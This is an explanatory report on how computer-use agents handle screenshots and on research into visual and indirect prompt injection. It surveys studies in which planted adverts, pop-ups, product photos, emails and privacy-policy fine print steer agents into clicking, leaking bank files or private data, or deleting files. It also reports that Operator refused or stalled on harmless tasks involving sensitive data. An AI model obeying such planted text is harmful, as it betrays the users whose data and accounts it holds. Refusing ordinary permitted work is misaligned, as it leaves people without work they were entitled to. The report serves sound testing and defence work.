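# Screenshots as a security and privacy risk in computer-use agents

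## How a computer-use agent reads the screen, and who can reach its screenshots

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer or phone by looking at its screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. People use these agents to fill in forms, test software, shop, and move data between programs that aren't otherwise connected. The agent is built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, including the agent's next action. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, so screenshots leave the user's device many times during a single task.

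This design creates two security problems. Anyone who can place something on the screen may be able to steer the agent, because the model processes a stranger's words together with the user's request. The screenshots may also reveal what else the user had open to anyone who can read them in transit or in storage.

### One purchase, step by step

When a user asks an agent to buy a kettle from an online shop, the model operates the computer only through a client program. The client takes screenshots, sends them to the model and carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model returns. According to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the client belongs to the developer and runs in an environment the developer controls. OpenAI's documentation and Google's *Computer Use* describe a similar exchange.

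The client first captures the screen, and how much it captures depends on its design. Anthropic's desktop tool captures the full display, so the picture of the kettle page can also contain a chat window, a calendar reminder and the titles of other browser tabs. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a separate product for tasks inside web pages, captures only the visible part of the page. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hides other apps while it works and leaves the terminal window out of its screenshots. At this stage the screenshot exists only on the machine that made it. OpenAI advises developers to keep it in memory, and notes in its setup recipes that a screenshot written to disk stays there until someone removes it.

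Next the client shrinks the screenshot, since models accept images only up to a certain size. Anthropic's sample code limits the longer side to 1,568 pixels and the whole image to 1.15 million pixels. A display of 1512 × 982 pixels exceeds only the second limit, so the scale factor is √(1,150,000 / 1,484,784), or about 0.88, and the model receives an image of 1330 × 864 pixels. If the model outputs a click at (1000, 600), the client divides both numbers by 0.88 and clicks at (1136, 682). Google instead uses a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, so the coordinates don't depend on image size, and the client converts them to pixels. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* ranks shrinking the screenshot before sending it as the most effective improvement a developer can make, because clicks otherwise miss their targets.

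Shrinking screenshots does not reliably keep their contents private. Anthropic's tool includes a zoom action that captures a chosen region at full resolution, so it can send small print in legible form moments after the first picture blurred it. Shrinking also means that the model receives a different picture from the one on the user's display, and image-scaling attacks exploit this difference.

Some agents then run the screenshot through a screen parser, a program that finds buttons, fields, text and images. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes the parser's output as a layer of numbered boxes, which the client draws over the screenshot, and a text list of each box's type, description and position. Researchers call these labels Set-of-Marks. The model can then ask for a click on box 14 instead of estimating where "Buy now" is. The parser in *MIP against Agent*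 works from the screenshot, while *ScienceBoard* (2025), a test environment for scientific software, takes its boxes from the operating system's accessibility data. Either way, the text list is a searchable second copy of part of the screen, so blacking out an account number in the screenshot does little if the list still contains it.

The client now assembles the model's input. Aichberger and colleagues count five parts: the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a record of earlier steps, the parser's text list and the annotated screenshot. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write one step of a simpler agent, which works from screenshots alone, as

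a_t = π(p, h_t, x_t)

where p is the prompt, containing both the developer's instructions and the user's request, h_t is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, x_t is the current screenshot, π is the model and a_t is the next action.

The conversation history affects privacy because it can cause the same screenshot to be sent many times. In Anthropic's sample loop, the client appends every result to the conversation and resends the whole conversation at each turn. If a purchase needs 20 screenshots, one per turn, and none are removed, the client sends 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 images. A bank notification in the third screenshot is sent 18 times. The client can drop old screenshots, but Anthropic advises against this on its newest models because it invalidates reasoning that the model recorded later. OpenAI's examples send only the new screenshot and an identifier for the previous response,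 so the earlier turns have to be available on OpenAI's side. Google's client adds the current web address to each screenshot, and web addresses often contain search terms or order numbers.

The model replies in text, typically with a short plan and an action such as a left click at given coordinates. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends having the model write a small program to operate the interface, which lets a single reply contain loops and many actions. A reply may also repeat what was on the screen, which makes it as sensitive as the screenshot.

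An action parser converts the model's reply into commands the operating system can execute. It recognises a fixed set of actions and scales the coordinates back to match the screen. The parser is the last point at which ordinary program code can refuse an action, and the wording of a web page cannot override that code. Google attaches a safety decision to some replies, and the client must ask the user before it carries out an action marked for confirmation. A single reply can contain several actions, such as clicking, typing and confirming, that together complete a purchase, so Anthropic tells developers who want human approval to ask for it before each consequential action runs.

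Executing an action changes things outside the agent. The shop receives the delivery address and a new order. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmission, even before the form is submitted. The client then captures the screen again, and the loop continues until the model requests no further action or the client reaches its step limit. The developer decides how long to keep the session's screenshots, keystrokes and files in its environment, while the provider's retention terms govern the copies sent to the provider.

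### Prompt injection

Suppose the kettle's seller has put a sentence in the product photo asking the reader to click a link elsewhere on the page. Du and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which the user wants the agent to press "Buy Now" but the agent follows the planted sentence.

Prompt injection is an attack in which content from an untrusted source enters a model's input and the model treats it as an instruction. In the indirect form, which concerns computer-use agents most, the attacker has no access to the AI system but writes something that the system will later process. In visual prompt injection, the attacker places the content where a screenshot will capture it.

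Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless program runs them. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate commands from data in advance so that the database cannot run the data, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models don't allow a similar fix, because a model only predicts the next token in a single sequence of tokens, the small units into which it divides its input. He concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection largely has.

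Developers label each passage of a model's input as coming from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train the model to rank these sources. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels determine which source the model attributes a passage to. They measured the attribution with small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only from the labels. When they labelled a whole conversation as user text, style outweighed the label, and passages written like model reasoning still registered as the model's own reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% among the injections with the least measured confusion about the source and 70%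 among those with the most.

These experiments delivered the hostile page as text. Screenshots are labelled even more coarsely, because the whole image arrives under a single label. The browser's address bar, a shop's prices, an advertiser's banner and a message from a stranger are all pixels in one tool result, and the format doesn't separate them. Anthropic warns that instructions on web pages or in images may override the user's instructions, so it runs classifiers on returned screenshots.

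Low success rates for familiar attacks do not show that a model will reliably resist others. In another of Ye and colleagues' tests, ordinary injected commands succeeded in 0–2% of runs on all but one model. Adding text that imitated the model's reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%. Newer models may do better, but a model can resist ordinary injected commands by recognising a known pattern, and that does not protect it against unfamiliar wording. The client program should therefore enforce OpenAI's rule that on-screen text never counts as permission, because repeating the rule in the model's instructions does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

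David C describes this condition with an old term, "confused deputy", which means a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a tricked model can do. For the kettle purchase, that means asking what the agent could reach through the user's logged-in accounts if it followed the seller's instructions.

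### Pixels and the text layer

An agent can read a web page from its rendering, the pixels that the browser draws, or from its text layer, the machine-readable text behind the page. The text layer includes the HTML, the DOM (the document tree that the browser builds from the HTML), and the accessibility tree (a compact description of headings, buttons and fields that serves screen readers for blind users). *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field that needs more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few in the accessibility tree. Playwright's *Snapshots* documents a browser-control tool that works from the accessibility tree and takes no screenshots. The tool gives every element a reference such as "e10", and the model clicks an element by naming its reference.

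The way an agent reads a page affects which planted text can reach it. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI readers. A text extractor passed on four of them: a block set not to display, white text on a white background, text in a one-pixel element, and a visible note. It dropped an HTML comment and the description attached to an image. A screenshot of the same page would have shown only the visible note. All three of Saxton's agent set-ups reported the instructions and obeyed none, though the test covered only one page and one home-built system.

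Documents can also contain text that isn't visible on the page. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz as a PDF, with five printed problems and a sixth that existed only in the file's text layer. Both assistants noticed that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page but solved it anyway. Howard ran each assistant only once with the altered file and once with a clean one, which is too few runs to estimate how often this happens. Still, a filter for malicious commands would not catch this form of steering, because the added problem was harmless algebra.

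On the open web, most known injections are in the text layer. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and other sources and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions. About 70% were in parts of the HTML that browsers never display. In trials with 13 models, compliance with injected instructions peaked at 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. The search matched known phrases in page source and response headers, so it could not detect text inside images, and its results do not show how common visual injections are.

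An agent that works from screenshots receives the words inside a picture, such as the kettle's photo, while an agent that reads only the document tree receives the photo's name and perhaps a description. Some websites exploit this difference. *WebFovea* (2026), a study of screenshot-based web agents, reports sites that hide numbers with custom fonts, so that the text layer holds meaningless characters and the digits appear only when the page is rendered.

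The division is less clear in practice. "Hidden" text in a rendering is sometimes just faint, and a model may read what a person overlooks. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) points out that a phone screenshot can include content beneath the camera cutout, which the user cannot see. The text layer also varies depending on who extracts it. Anthropic's browser tool specifies that a page read returns only visible elements unless the model asks for more, but the developer's code has to apply that filter, and the API does not check it. A defender should therefore put harmless marker text in each hiding place and test what the extractor passes on.

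Screenshots and structured text each miss information, so many designs use both. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that about 43% of the elements needing a description in a collection of Android screens had none. The figure for input fields was 73%. Interfaces drawn on a canvas or streamed from a remote desktop often have no useful text layer. However, *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) observes that a screenshot-based agent must scroll to find a button that the document tree may already list. Structured text can also help protect agents from deceptive design. In *SusBench* (2025), a test of deceptive web design, 16 of the 19 pop-up adverts that deceived anyone deceived people or screenshot-only agents. Agents that also received the page's elements could find the obscure close button more easily. According to *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, designs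 are nonetheless moving towards screenshots alone because every platform can supply them.

An agent that reads both the screenshot and the page's structure is exposed to attacks on either, as *Mind the Web* (2025) notes of hybrid designs. A defender cannot assume that a correct price on the kettle page will outweigh a false one in the code behind it. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of conflict by changing one value in a page's structure, leaving the screenshot untouched, and asking models what the screen showed. From the screenshot alone, seven models answered correctly in 85–93% of cases. When they also received the altered structure, they gave its value in 30–75% of the cases they had previously read correctly. The effect was strongest for text and weaker for icons. It also occurred without tampering, on live pages whose structure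 had gone out of date within seconds, where models followed the stale value in up to 88% of cases. The test did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so current rates may differ.

### Who can put pixels on the screen

An outsider rarely controls the whole screen. Aichberger and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a small part of it, such as an image in a social media post or a desktop wallpaper. Du and colleagues distinguish between a seller who uploads product pictures and the website owner, who controls the entire page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) records many places where researchers have put test injections, including pop-ups, adverts and forum comments.

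| Who | Area they control | What the defender must protect |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | A banner or pop-up, on every page that carries it | The agent's course: which links it opens and what it downloads |
| Seller | Product photos, title and description | The order: item, quantity, price and payee |
| Forum poster or reviewer | One comment and any picture in it | The user's account on that site, including private messages |
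| Email sender | Subject line in the inbox; the whole message once open | Other messages, and the ability to send in the user's name |
| Website owner | The entire page, including false dialogs | Data the agent types there, and sessions in other tabs |
| Another app | Notifications, its own windows, sometimes the wallpaper | Files, settings and every other open program |

How much of the screen someone controls is a poor guide to the danger they pose. A forum comment fills only a few lines, but if the agent is logged in as a forum administrator, instructions in that comment could lead it to misuse an administrator's powers. Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators planted most of the instructions meant for machines in their main crawl (80.6% of cases), followed by contributors such as job advertisers (17.6%) and commenters (1.8%). Many of the operators wanted to keep AI crawlers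 away or detect them. Such instructions can make an agent abandon its task even when the site has no interest in robbing the user.

### Who can see the copies

Encryption between the client and the provider stops eavesdroppers on the network, but the parties at either end still hold the screenshots in readable form. Security logging can create more copies. David C advises operators to log enough to spot an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output, and a computer-use agent's full input includes the screenshots.

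| Who | What they can see | What the defender must protect |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every picture and text list the client sends, including earlier turns | Content the task does not need, before it leaves the device |
| Agent vendor or host of a remote browser | The live screen and whatever the service records | The logged-in session and its recordings |
| Log reader, such as a developer or support worker | Full model inputs and outputs, where the log keeps them | Access to the log, and how long it lasts |
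| Thief with the device, a backup or a stolen login | Screenshots and session histories left in storage | The stored files, through encryption and deletion |
| Another program or user on the device | Shared folders and any open view of the agent's desktop | The capture folder and the viewer |

Local access is the easiest of these to overlook. OpenAI's practice desktop, for instance, includes a viewer with no password. The viewer is reachable only from the host computer, but any user of that computer can open it, so OpenAI restricts the example to a trusted, single-user machine.

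The same person can belong in both tables. A seller has no access to the agent's screenshots, but an agent that follows an instruction the seller planted may copy something from another window into a form on the seller's page. Redacting the screenshots limits what the model could copy, and restricting where the agent may send data limits what the seller could receive.

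## Testing an agent against instructions a person could see

The simplest way to test whether strangers can steer an agent is to plant an instruction that anyone looking at the screen could read. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, puts the instruction where an outsider could have written it, and checks what the agent did to the computer. Neither the tester nor an attacker needs access to the model's internals, and an attacker has little reason to try anything subtler if readable instructions work.

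### Building a test case

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases, each pairing a harmless task with a harmful one. Each case has a user's request, a web page, an instruction on that page and an environment for the agent to run in. A separate file records the attacker's aim, which is used only for scoring and never given to the agent. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest kettle on a copy of a shop's website, where a seller's product photo tells the reader to upload a bank statement before paying.

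As a first control, the tester runs the agent on a clean page to check that it can do the harmless task. Otherwise, a task that would have failed anyway can look like a successful attack. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), a false notice that the task was finished appeared to stop GPT-4o, but GPT-4o completed none of the multi-step tasks even without interference. A second control keeps the planted element and removes the instruction, which shows whether the agent reacts to the words or just to an unfamiliar box.

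The location of an instruction determines which attacker the test represents. For example, altering an online shop's checkout button tests whether an agent resists a dishonest shop rather than a dishonest seller using it. Cao and colleagues placed instructions in pop-up adverts on copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, in a chat message on a copy of Messenger, and in an email in a copied inbox.

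The sandbox should contain fake files and accounts that an attacker would want to steal. To test an instruction to fill in a form with bank details, Cao and colleagues put a mock bank file on the agent's machine. Their browser agents, which could not reach local files, had an invented user's Google Drive account instead. For one trial in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the test machine further by copying a music site onto it, redirecting the site's real address to the copy, and blocking all outgoing traffic.

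However, isolation can hide the result of an attack. When Saban reran some of the VPI-Bench pages, several agents tried to reach the attacker's destination but met a login page that the test setup could not get past, so it is unknown what they would have sent. A better sandbox includes a dummy server that accepts and records the upload.

After the run, a program compares the state of the sandbox with what the user asked for. The order should show one kettle, at the listed price, going to the user's address. The bank file should be unchanged, and the dummy server should have received nothing. Leaks are easier to trace if every fake file contains its own account number, because a number in the server's log then identifies the file that leaked. Saban puts similar unique markers, known as canaries, in the planted instructions, and software looks for them in what the agent types and where it navigates.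 The reference answers also need to stay fixed. Saban discarded a bank-balance task, along with two apparent attack successes, because the correct balance had changed during the experiment.

### What a click count leaves out

Many tests have measured only whether the agent makes the first click. The best-known early example is *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024). It used 50 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 web tasks from VisualWebArena, both public collections, with pop-ups drawn into the agents' screenshots wherever there was room. Five models of that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clicked the pop-up on 86% of the steps where it appeared. Averaged over the models and setups, task success fell from about 35% to about 18%, a relative drop of 47%.

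A system prompt line telling GPT-4 Turbo to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect. The model's click rate on desktop screenshots was 95.9% with the line and 93.3% without it. A more specific warning that also mentioned instructions to click lowered the rate to 52%. Blank pop-ups drew clicks on at most 3.7% of steps, so the pop-ups' wording was responsible for the effect.

These results are now out of date, and the setup favoured the attacker even then. By default, the pop-up contained a summary of the user's request, which a real advertiser would not know. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the click rate fell by about 61%.

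The 86% is also a share of steps, whereas a defender usually cares about tasks. In one variant, with a warning repeated at every step and slightly reworded pop-ups, the agent clicked a pop-up on only 10.4% of steps but did so at least once in 44% of tasks. The step rate can also overstate the problem. The test software ignored every click, so the pop-up could reappear, and *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent tries again when an advert stays in place after a click. Some of the 86% is therefore probably the same mistake repeated.

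Wang and colleagues tested adverts within the limits an advertiser would face. The advert could contain text, images and a link but no code, and its author did not know the user's request. A program inserted it into test pages in formats modelled on Google's advertising service. They worded the advert as an obstacle to the task, with a button to close it. It disappeared after one click, and they counted the tasks in which the agent clicked. GPT-4o clicked in 93.5% of web tasks when it received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 66.7%. Neither model clicked an ordinary coffee advert or one containing an order to abandon all earlier instructions.

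Size affected the click rate more than format did. In a further test with numbered labels on the screenshot, GPT-4o clicked a pop-up in 38.0% of tasks when it covered 4% of the screen, 94.0% when it covered 8% and 94.4% when it covered 12%. It clicked banners in 77.3% of tasks and sidebar adverts in 81.0%. General warnings again had no useful effect. Only a warning that named the exact button helped much, and even then the click rate was 56.9%.

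These clicks may represent little harm. A careful person would also close an advert that blocks the page, and in this test the click closed the advert and did nothing else. GPT-4o completed 45.8% of its tasks with the advert and 44.9% without it. The danger would come from the page behind the link, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what an agent would do there. They also did not submit the adverts to a real advertising network, whose reviewers might have refused them.

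Some newer tests still score only clicks. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) scores its interactive cases by the coordinates a model proposes to click, without completing the action. It contrasts this with WASP, an earlier web benchmark that reports an attacker's partial progress separately from completed goals. Proposed clicks are easy to measure and useful for comparing versions of an agent. End-to-end success is a stricter standard because it counts an attack only if the harmful change was made on the computer or data left it.

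### Attempted and completed attacks

Cao and colleagues come closer to that standard by reporting two numbers. If N is the number of attack cases, then

attempted rate = N_attempted / N

success rate = N_successful / N

An attack counts as attempted when the agent takes any action towards the attacker's goal, and as successful when the agent carries out every step. Of the 306 cases, 219 need access to local files or commands and 87 need only a browser. Amazon, Booking and BBC have 79 cases each, email has 46 and Messenger 23. About 55% of the cases aim both to steal private data and to perform an unauthorised action such as deleting a file.

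The table gives attempted and completed attacks as percentages, averaged over three runs. The first two rows show agents with access to the whole computer, built on Anthropic's computer-use framework. The other rows show browser agents running on Browser Use, an open-source framework that connects models to a web browser.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
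| Computer: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Computer: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Browser: GPT-5 | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| Browser: GPT-4o | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
| Browser: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
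| Browser: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
| Browser: Llama 4 Maverick | 100 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |
| Browser: DeepSeek-V3 | 100 / 79.0 | 100 / 75.4 | 100 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

An agent can complete fewer attacks than it attempts because it is incompetent. Cao and colleagues also tested UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate interfaces. It attempted 79% of the attacks on Amazon and 70% on Messenger but completed none, because it could not carry out the steps. Judged by completed attacks alone, it would have looked like the safest agent in the study. A more capable successor that attempted attacks as often would be dangerous, so a tester should record both the attempt and completion rates and retest after every change of model.

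Another problem is that the success rate leaves out partly completed attacks. If an attack tells an agent to upload a private file and then delete it, and the agent only uploads it, the attack isn't counted as a success even though the file has leaked. Scoring each harm separately would avoid this, which matters here because more than half the cases combine two harms.

Three language models scored each run by reading its log and voting. On 100 logs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the vote matched the labels for attempts in 98% of cases and for completion in 95%. That is good agreement, but the human labellers were reading logs too, so both would count an upload that the log recorded but that had silently failed. The log is the right place to look for attempts, but the state of the sandbox is better evidence of completion. The scoring method can also affect the results. In *INFUSE*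 (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents in general, a judging model counted 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while fixed checks counted 15.4%.

An agent may also fail to attempt an attack for more than one reason. In Cao and colleagues' analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the planted text as an attack in 64.4% of Booking cases and 66.5% of BBC cases. On email, both Claude models did so in fewer than 16% of cases. An inbox is full of requests from other people, so one more stands out less than a strange pop-up on a news site.

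The email and Messenger figures warrant some caution. The computer-use agents faced only 13 Messenger cases and the browser agents 10, so a single case changes the Messenger result by eight to ten percentage points.

Cao and colleagues also varied when the agent encountered the attack on these two platforms. An early injection was in the first screenshot, for instance as the top email in the inbox, and a late one appeared only after the agent had worked through other messages. Rates stayed high in both positions, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late injections and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early ones. With so few cases, this difference between the models may be chance, but the results give testers reason to check later screens as well as the first.

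A defensive system prompt also failed to help overall. It told the agents not to follow on-screen instructions that didn't fit the user's original intent. Across four agents and five platforms, it lowered some rates and raised others.

### When the attack resembles the task

Changing the user's request produced the sharpest contrast in the study. Cao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same malicious emails with each request, and it attempted the attack in 29 of 30 runs (96.67%) when asked to reply to emails, but in 5 of 30 (16.67%) when asked for a summary. They tested each request on ten browser cases, with three runs of each case.

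Cao and colleagues conclude that an agent is more likely to adopt an injected instruction when the instruction resembles the user's task. Replying to emails already involves writing and sending messages, and most of the attacks asked the agent to send something. The conclusion is plausible, and it makes the choice of harmless task one of the most important decisions in designing a test. A vendor who tested only summaries would report a rate almost six times lower than one who tested only replies, even with the same model and emails.

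The explanation has limits. The comparison covers only one model on one platform. The request to reply is also ambiguous, because the user did ask the agent to answer emails, including a stranger's, and the agent's error is in what it sends. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by writing a request that settles in advance which replies overstep it. An unrelated task doesn't reliably protect an agent either. The BBC task was also to summarise, yet the browser agents attempted at least 94.7% of the attacks there.

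### Separating the screenshot from the HTML

Cao and colleagues note that their planted instructions were in the HTML as well as on the screen, so a browser agent could read them without looking at a picture. The browser agents' rates near 100% therefore do not show that words in a picture can take over an agent.

The clearest case is DeepSeek-V3, which attempted every attack on Amazon, Booking and BBC even though it very probably received no screenshots. According to Browser Use's *LLM providers* page, the framework switches screenshots off for DeepSeek models because they don't support images. The page does not identify the framework version that Cao and colleagues ran. But *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public attack competition, left the later DeepSeek V3.1 out of its computer-use scenarios for the same reason. If DeepSeek-V3 received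 no screenshots, the attacks on it were text injections, and their success suggests that the text layer alone could have produced the other browser agents' results.

A rerun today might not reproduce that condition. DeepSeek's *Vision* documentation states that the company's current Flash model accepts images. Testers should record what the client sent at each step, since a model's name doesn't show which channels the model used.

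The computer-use rows are better evidence about screenshots because Anthropic's agent works from rendered images. Its highest attack success rate was 51.3%. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap between computer-use and browser agents partly to Anthropic's added defences, but the two groups also faced different cases and received different inputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both groups and was not consistently safer as a computer-use agent. It completed 31.7% of the Amazon attacks as a computer-use agent and 100% as a browser agent, but on Messenger it completed 46.2% as a computer-use agent and 16.7% as a browser agent.

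Wang and colleagues' advert tests separate the visual and text channels more clearly. On the same web tasks, they gave the models either the accessibility tree alone or the tree with a screenshot. Adding the screenshot raised GPT-4o's click rate from 73.2% to 93.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 37.9% to 66.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31.5% to 67.1%. In OSWorld's web tasks, GPT-4o clicked in 94.9% of cases when given only the screenshot. An instruction seen only in a screenshot can therefore be enough to get a model to click, at least for models of that period.

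To isolate the effect of the screenshot, a developer can run each case with the screenshot alone, with the text layer alone, and with both. Browser Use has a setting that withholds screenshots, which allows the text-only run. *SEAM* (2026) does not study injections, but its setup shows one way to deliver content only through the screenshot. Most of its agents receive a screenshot and a list of labelled buttons and fields. The list leaves out body text, so the content of an email reaches the agent only as pixels.

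### Fine print, and how people compare

People can miss a readable instruction because of where it appears. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) put instructions in privacy policies that popped up before a form could be submitted, using ordinary readable prose rather than the near-invisible text of some other attacks. They took 39 tasks from 19 websites, such as looking up a flight or filling in a government form, and made six altered versions of each page, for a total of 234 cases. Six agents worked through all the cases, and 39 people divided the same cases among themselves, six each.

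Each agent's prompt contained an invented person's details, including a credit score and a health insurance number, along with an instruction to protect privacy. The tester could then check whether the agent typed any details the task didn't require.

| What the page contained | What counted as success | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions inside a privacy policy | Following them and giving inappropriate data | 18–74% | 90% |
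| A field asking for irrelevant private data | Filling it in | 8–77% | 74% |
| A link to a phishing page | Opening it and entering private data | 0–38% | 38% |
| A paid membership, switched on in advance | Leaving it on | 74–100% | 77% |
| An emotional appeal to buy a membership | Opting in | 0–3% | 69% |
| A link that freezes the page | Clicking it more than twice | 0–18% | 10% |

On the fine print, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in 74.4% of cases, DeepSeek-V3 in 71.8%, GPT-4o in 66.7%, Llama 3.3 in 59.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 41.0%. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial browser agent, failed in 17.9%. Chen and colleagues describe all six as screenshot-based, but DeepSeek-V3 ran on Browser Use here too, so the same doubt about its input applies.

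Operator resisted attacks but completed only 48.7% of the fine-print tasks, against 97.4% for GPT-4o, because it stopped or asked the user whenever it encountered sensitive data, even data the task required. That caution may be right for a tax form, but an agent that refuses everything would also resist every attack. A test report should therefore state how many harmless tasks the agent finished as well as how many attacks it resisted.

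Of the 39 human participants in the study, 38 accepted the malicious policy, and 35 then entered data that the task did not need. These results are only loosely comparable with the agents' results, because an attack on an agent succeeded only if the agent carried out the planted instruction, while a person only had to agree to the policy and then enter inappropriate data. The participants were also playing an invented character and had nothing of their own to lose. Even so, the result is evidence against relying on a supervising user to catch this kind of text.

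The study gives two human failure rates for the preselected membership, 76.9% in its results table, as above, and 35.9% in its discussion. If the lower figure is correct, people were far more alert than agents to unwanted defaults, but if the higher one is, they did slightly worse than Operator, which failed in 74.4% of cases. The two figures for the emotional appeal, 69.2% and 66.7%, differ only slightly, and people did much worse than any agent on either figure.

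The default belongs in a test of an agent's judgement, with a separate score. It is not an injection, because nobody instructs the agent to do anything, so a defence that looks for planted commands would find nothing.

### Pages that change between visits

Unlike real web pages, test pages usually stay the same from run to run. On a real shopping site, for example, two identical searches return the same products in different places, among different banners. Zhang, Li and colleagues examined how this variation affects an attacker who can only upload a picture. They built templates of six shopping, social media and music sites, filled them with an average of more than 5,000 real items per site, and varied the position and surroundings of the attacker's picture. They tested four open models, with 1,200 test cases per site.

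Earlier attacks mostly failed under these conditions. The malicious image patches of Aichberger and colleagues worked in 5.8% to 11.1% of cases on average, depending on the model, and a simpler method worked in 3.9% to 6.4%. Zhang, Li and colleagues then prepared pictures on a large variety of simulated pages, and the success rate rose to between 16.6% and 50.1%. A test on one fixed page can therefore overstate the success of an attack that depends on that exact page, and it gives little evidence of what an attacker who has prepared for changes could do.

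These pictures had pixels optimised against a known model and contained no readable instruction, so the percentages don't apply to legible text. A tester can still use the same design by moving the kettle seller's photo up and down the results, changing the neighbouring products and rewording the user's request, then reporting the average and the spread.

The study counted an attack as successful only if the model's output exactly matched the attacker's chosen navigation command. Even an extra space or a "www" counted as a failure, so the rates are a conservative measure of how often the attack steered the model. These tests did not execute the commands, so the rates measure only the model's output. Only one trial, on an isolated copy of a music site, ran the attack in full. The agent opened the playlist the user had asked for when it saw the original picture, but went straight to a promotional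 page when it saw the altered one. This single trial shows that the attack can work from start to finish, but not how often it would.

### Results on newer models

All the models in these studies are old, and the few published retests give much lower rates. Saban ran 50 trials with VPI-Bench pages on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents tried to carry out the attack in 1 of 30 trials with pop-ups, compared with almost 100% for the older browser agents. They tried in 5 of 20 trials where the malicious text was part of the page's own content.

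The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 0.1% to 17% for the pop-ups and from about 9% to 49% for the text in the page. The rates also count attempts, and because the login pages cut several runs short, they don't show how many attacks would have caused harm.

Saban's larger experiment had a similar result. Hand-written attacks on copies of banking, email, shopping and other sites failed in all 140 multi-step trials with the same two models. Software checked for success by tracking what the agent typed, where it clicked and navigated, and whether its actions changed the state of the site. The agents received both a screenshot and the accessibility tree, so this result does not isolate the effect of the screenshots either.

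The system prompt made no difference in these tests, even when it encouraged the agent to follow any instructions on the page. Saban infers that the resistance comes from the models' training. But when the same models acted as coding agents and loaded instruction files containing hand-written attacks, the most effective one succeeded in all 40 trials on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. A good result on web pages is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks when it opens documents or runs commands.

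Newer models also don't always resist attacks better. In *INFUSE*, the judging model classified 26.3% of attacked runs as compromised for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4, and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Those agents were not specifically visual, but the figures are reason enough to rerun a test whenever the underlying model changes.

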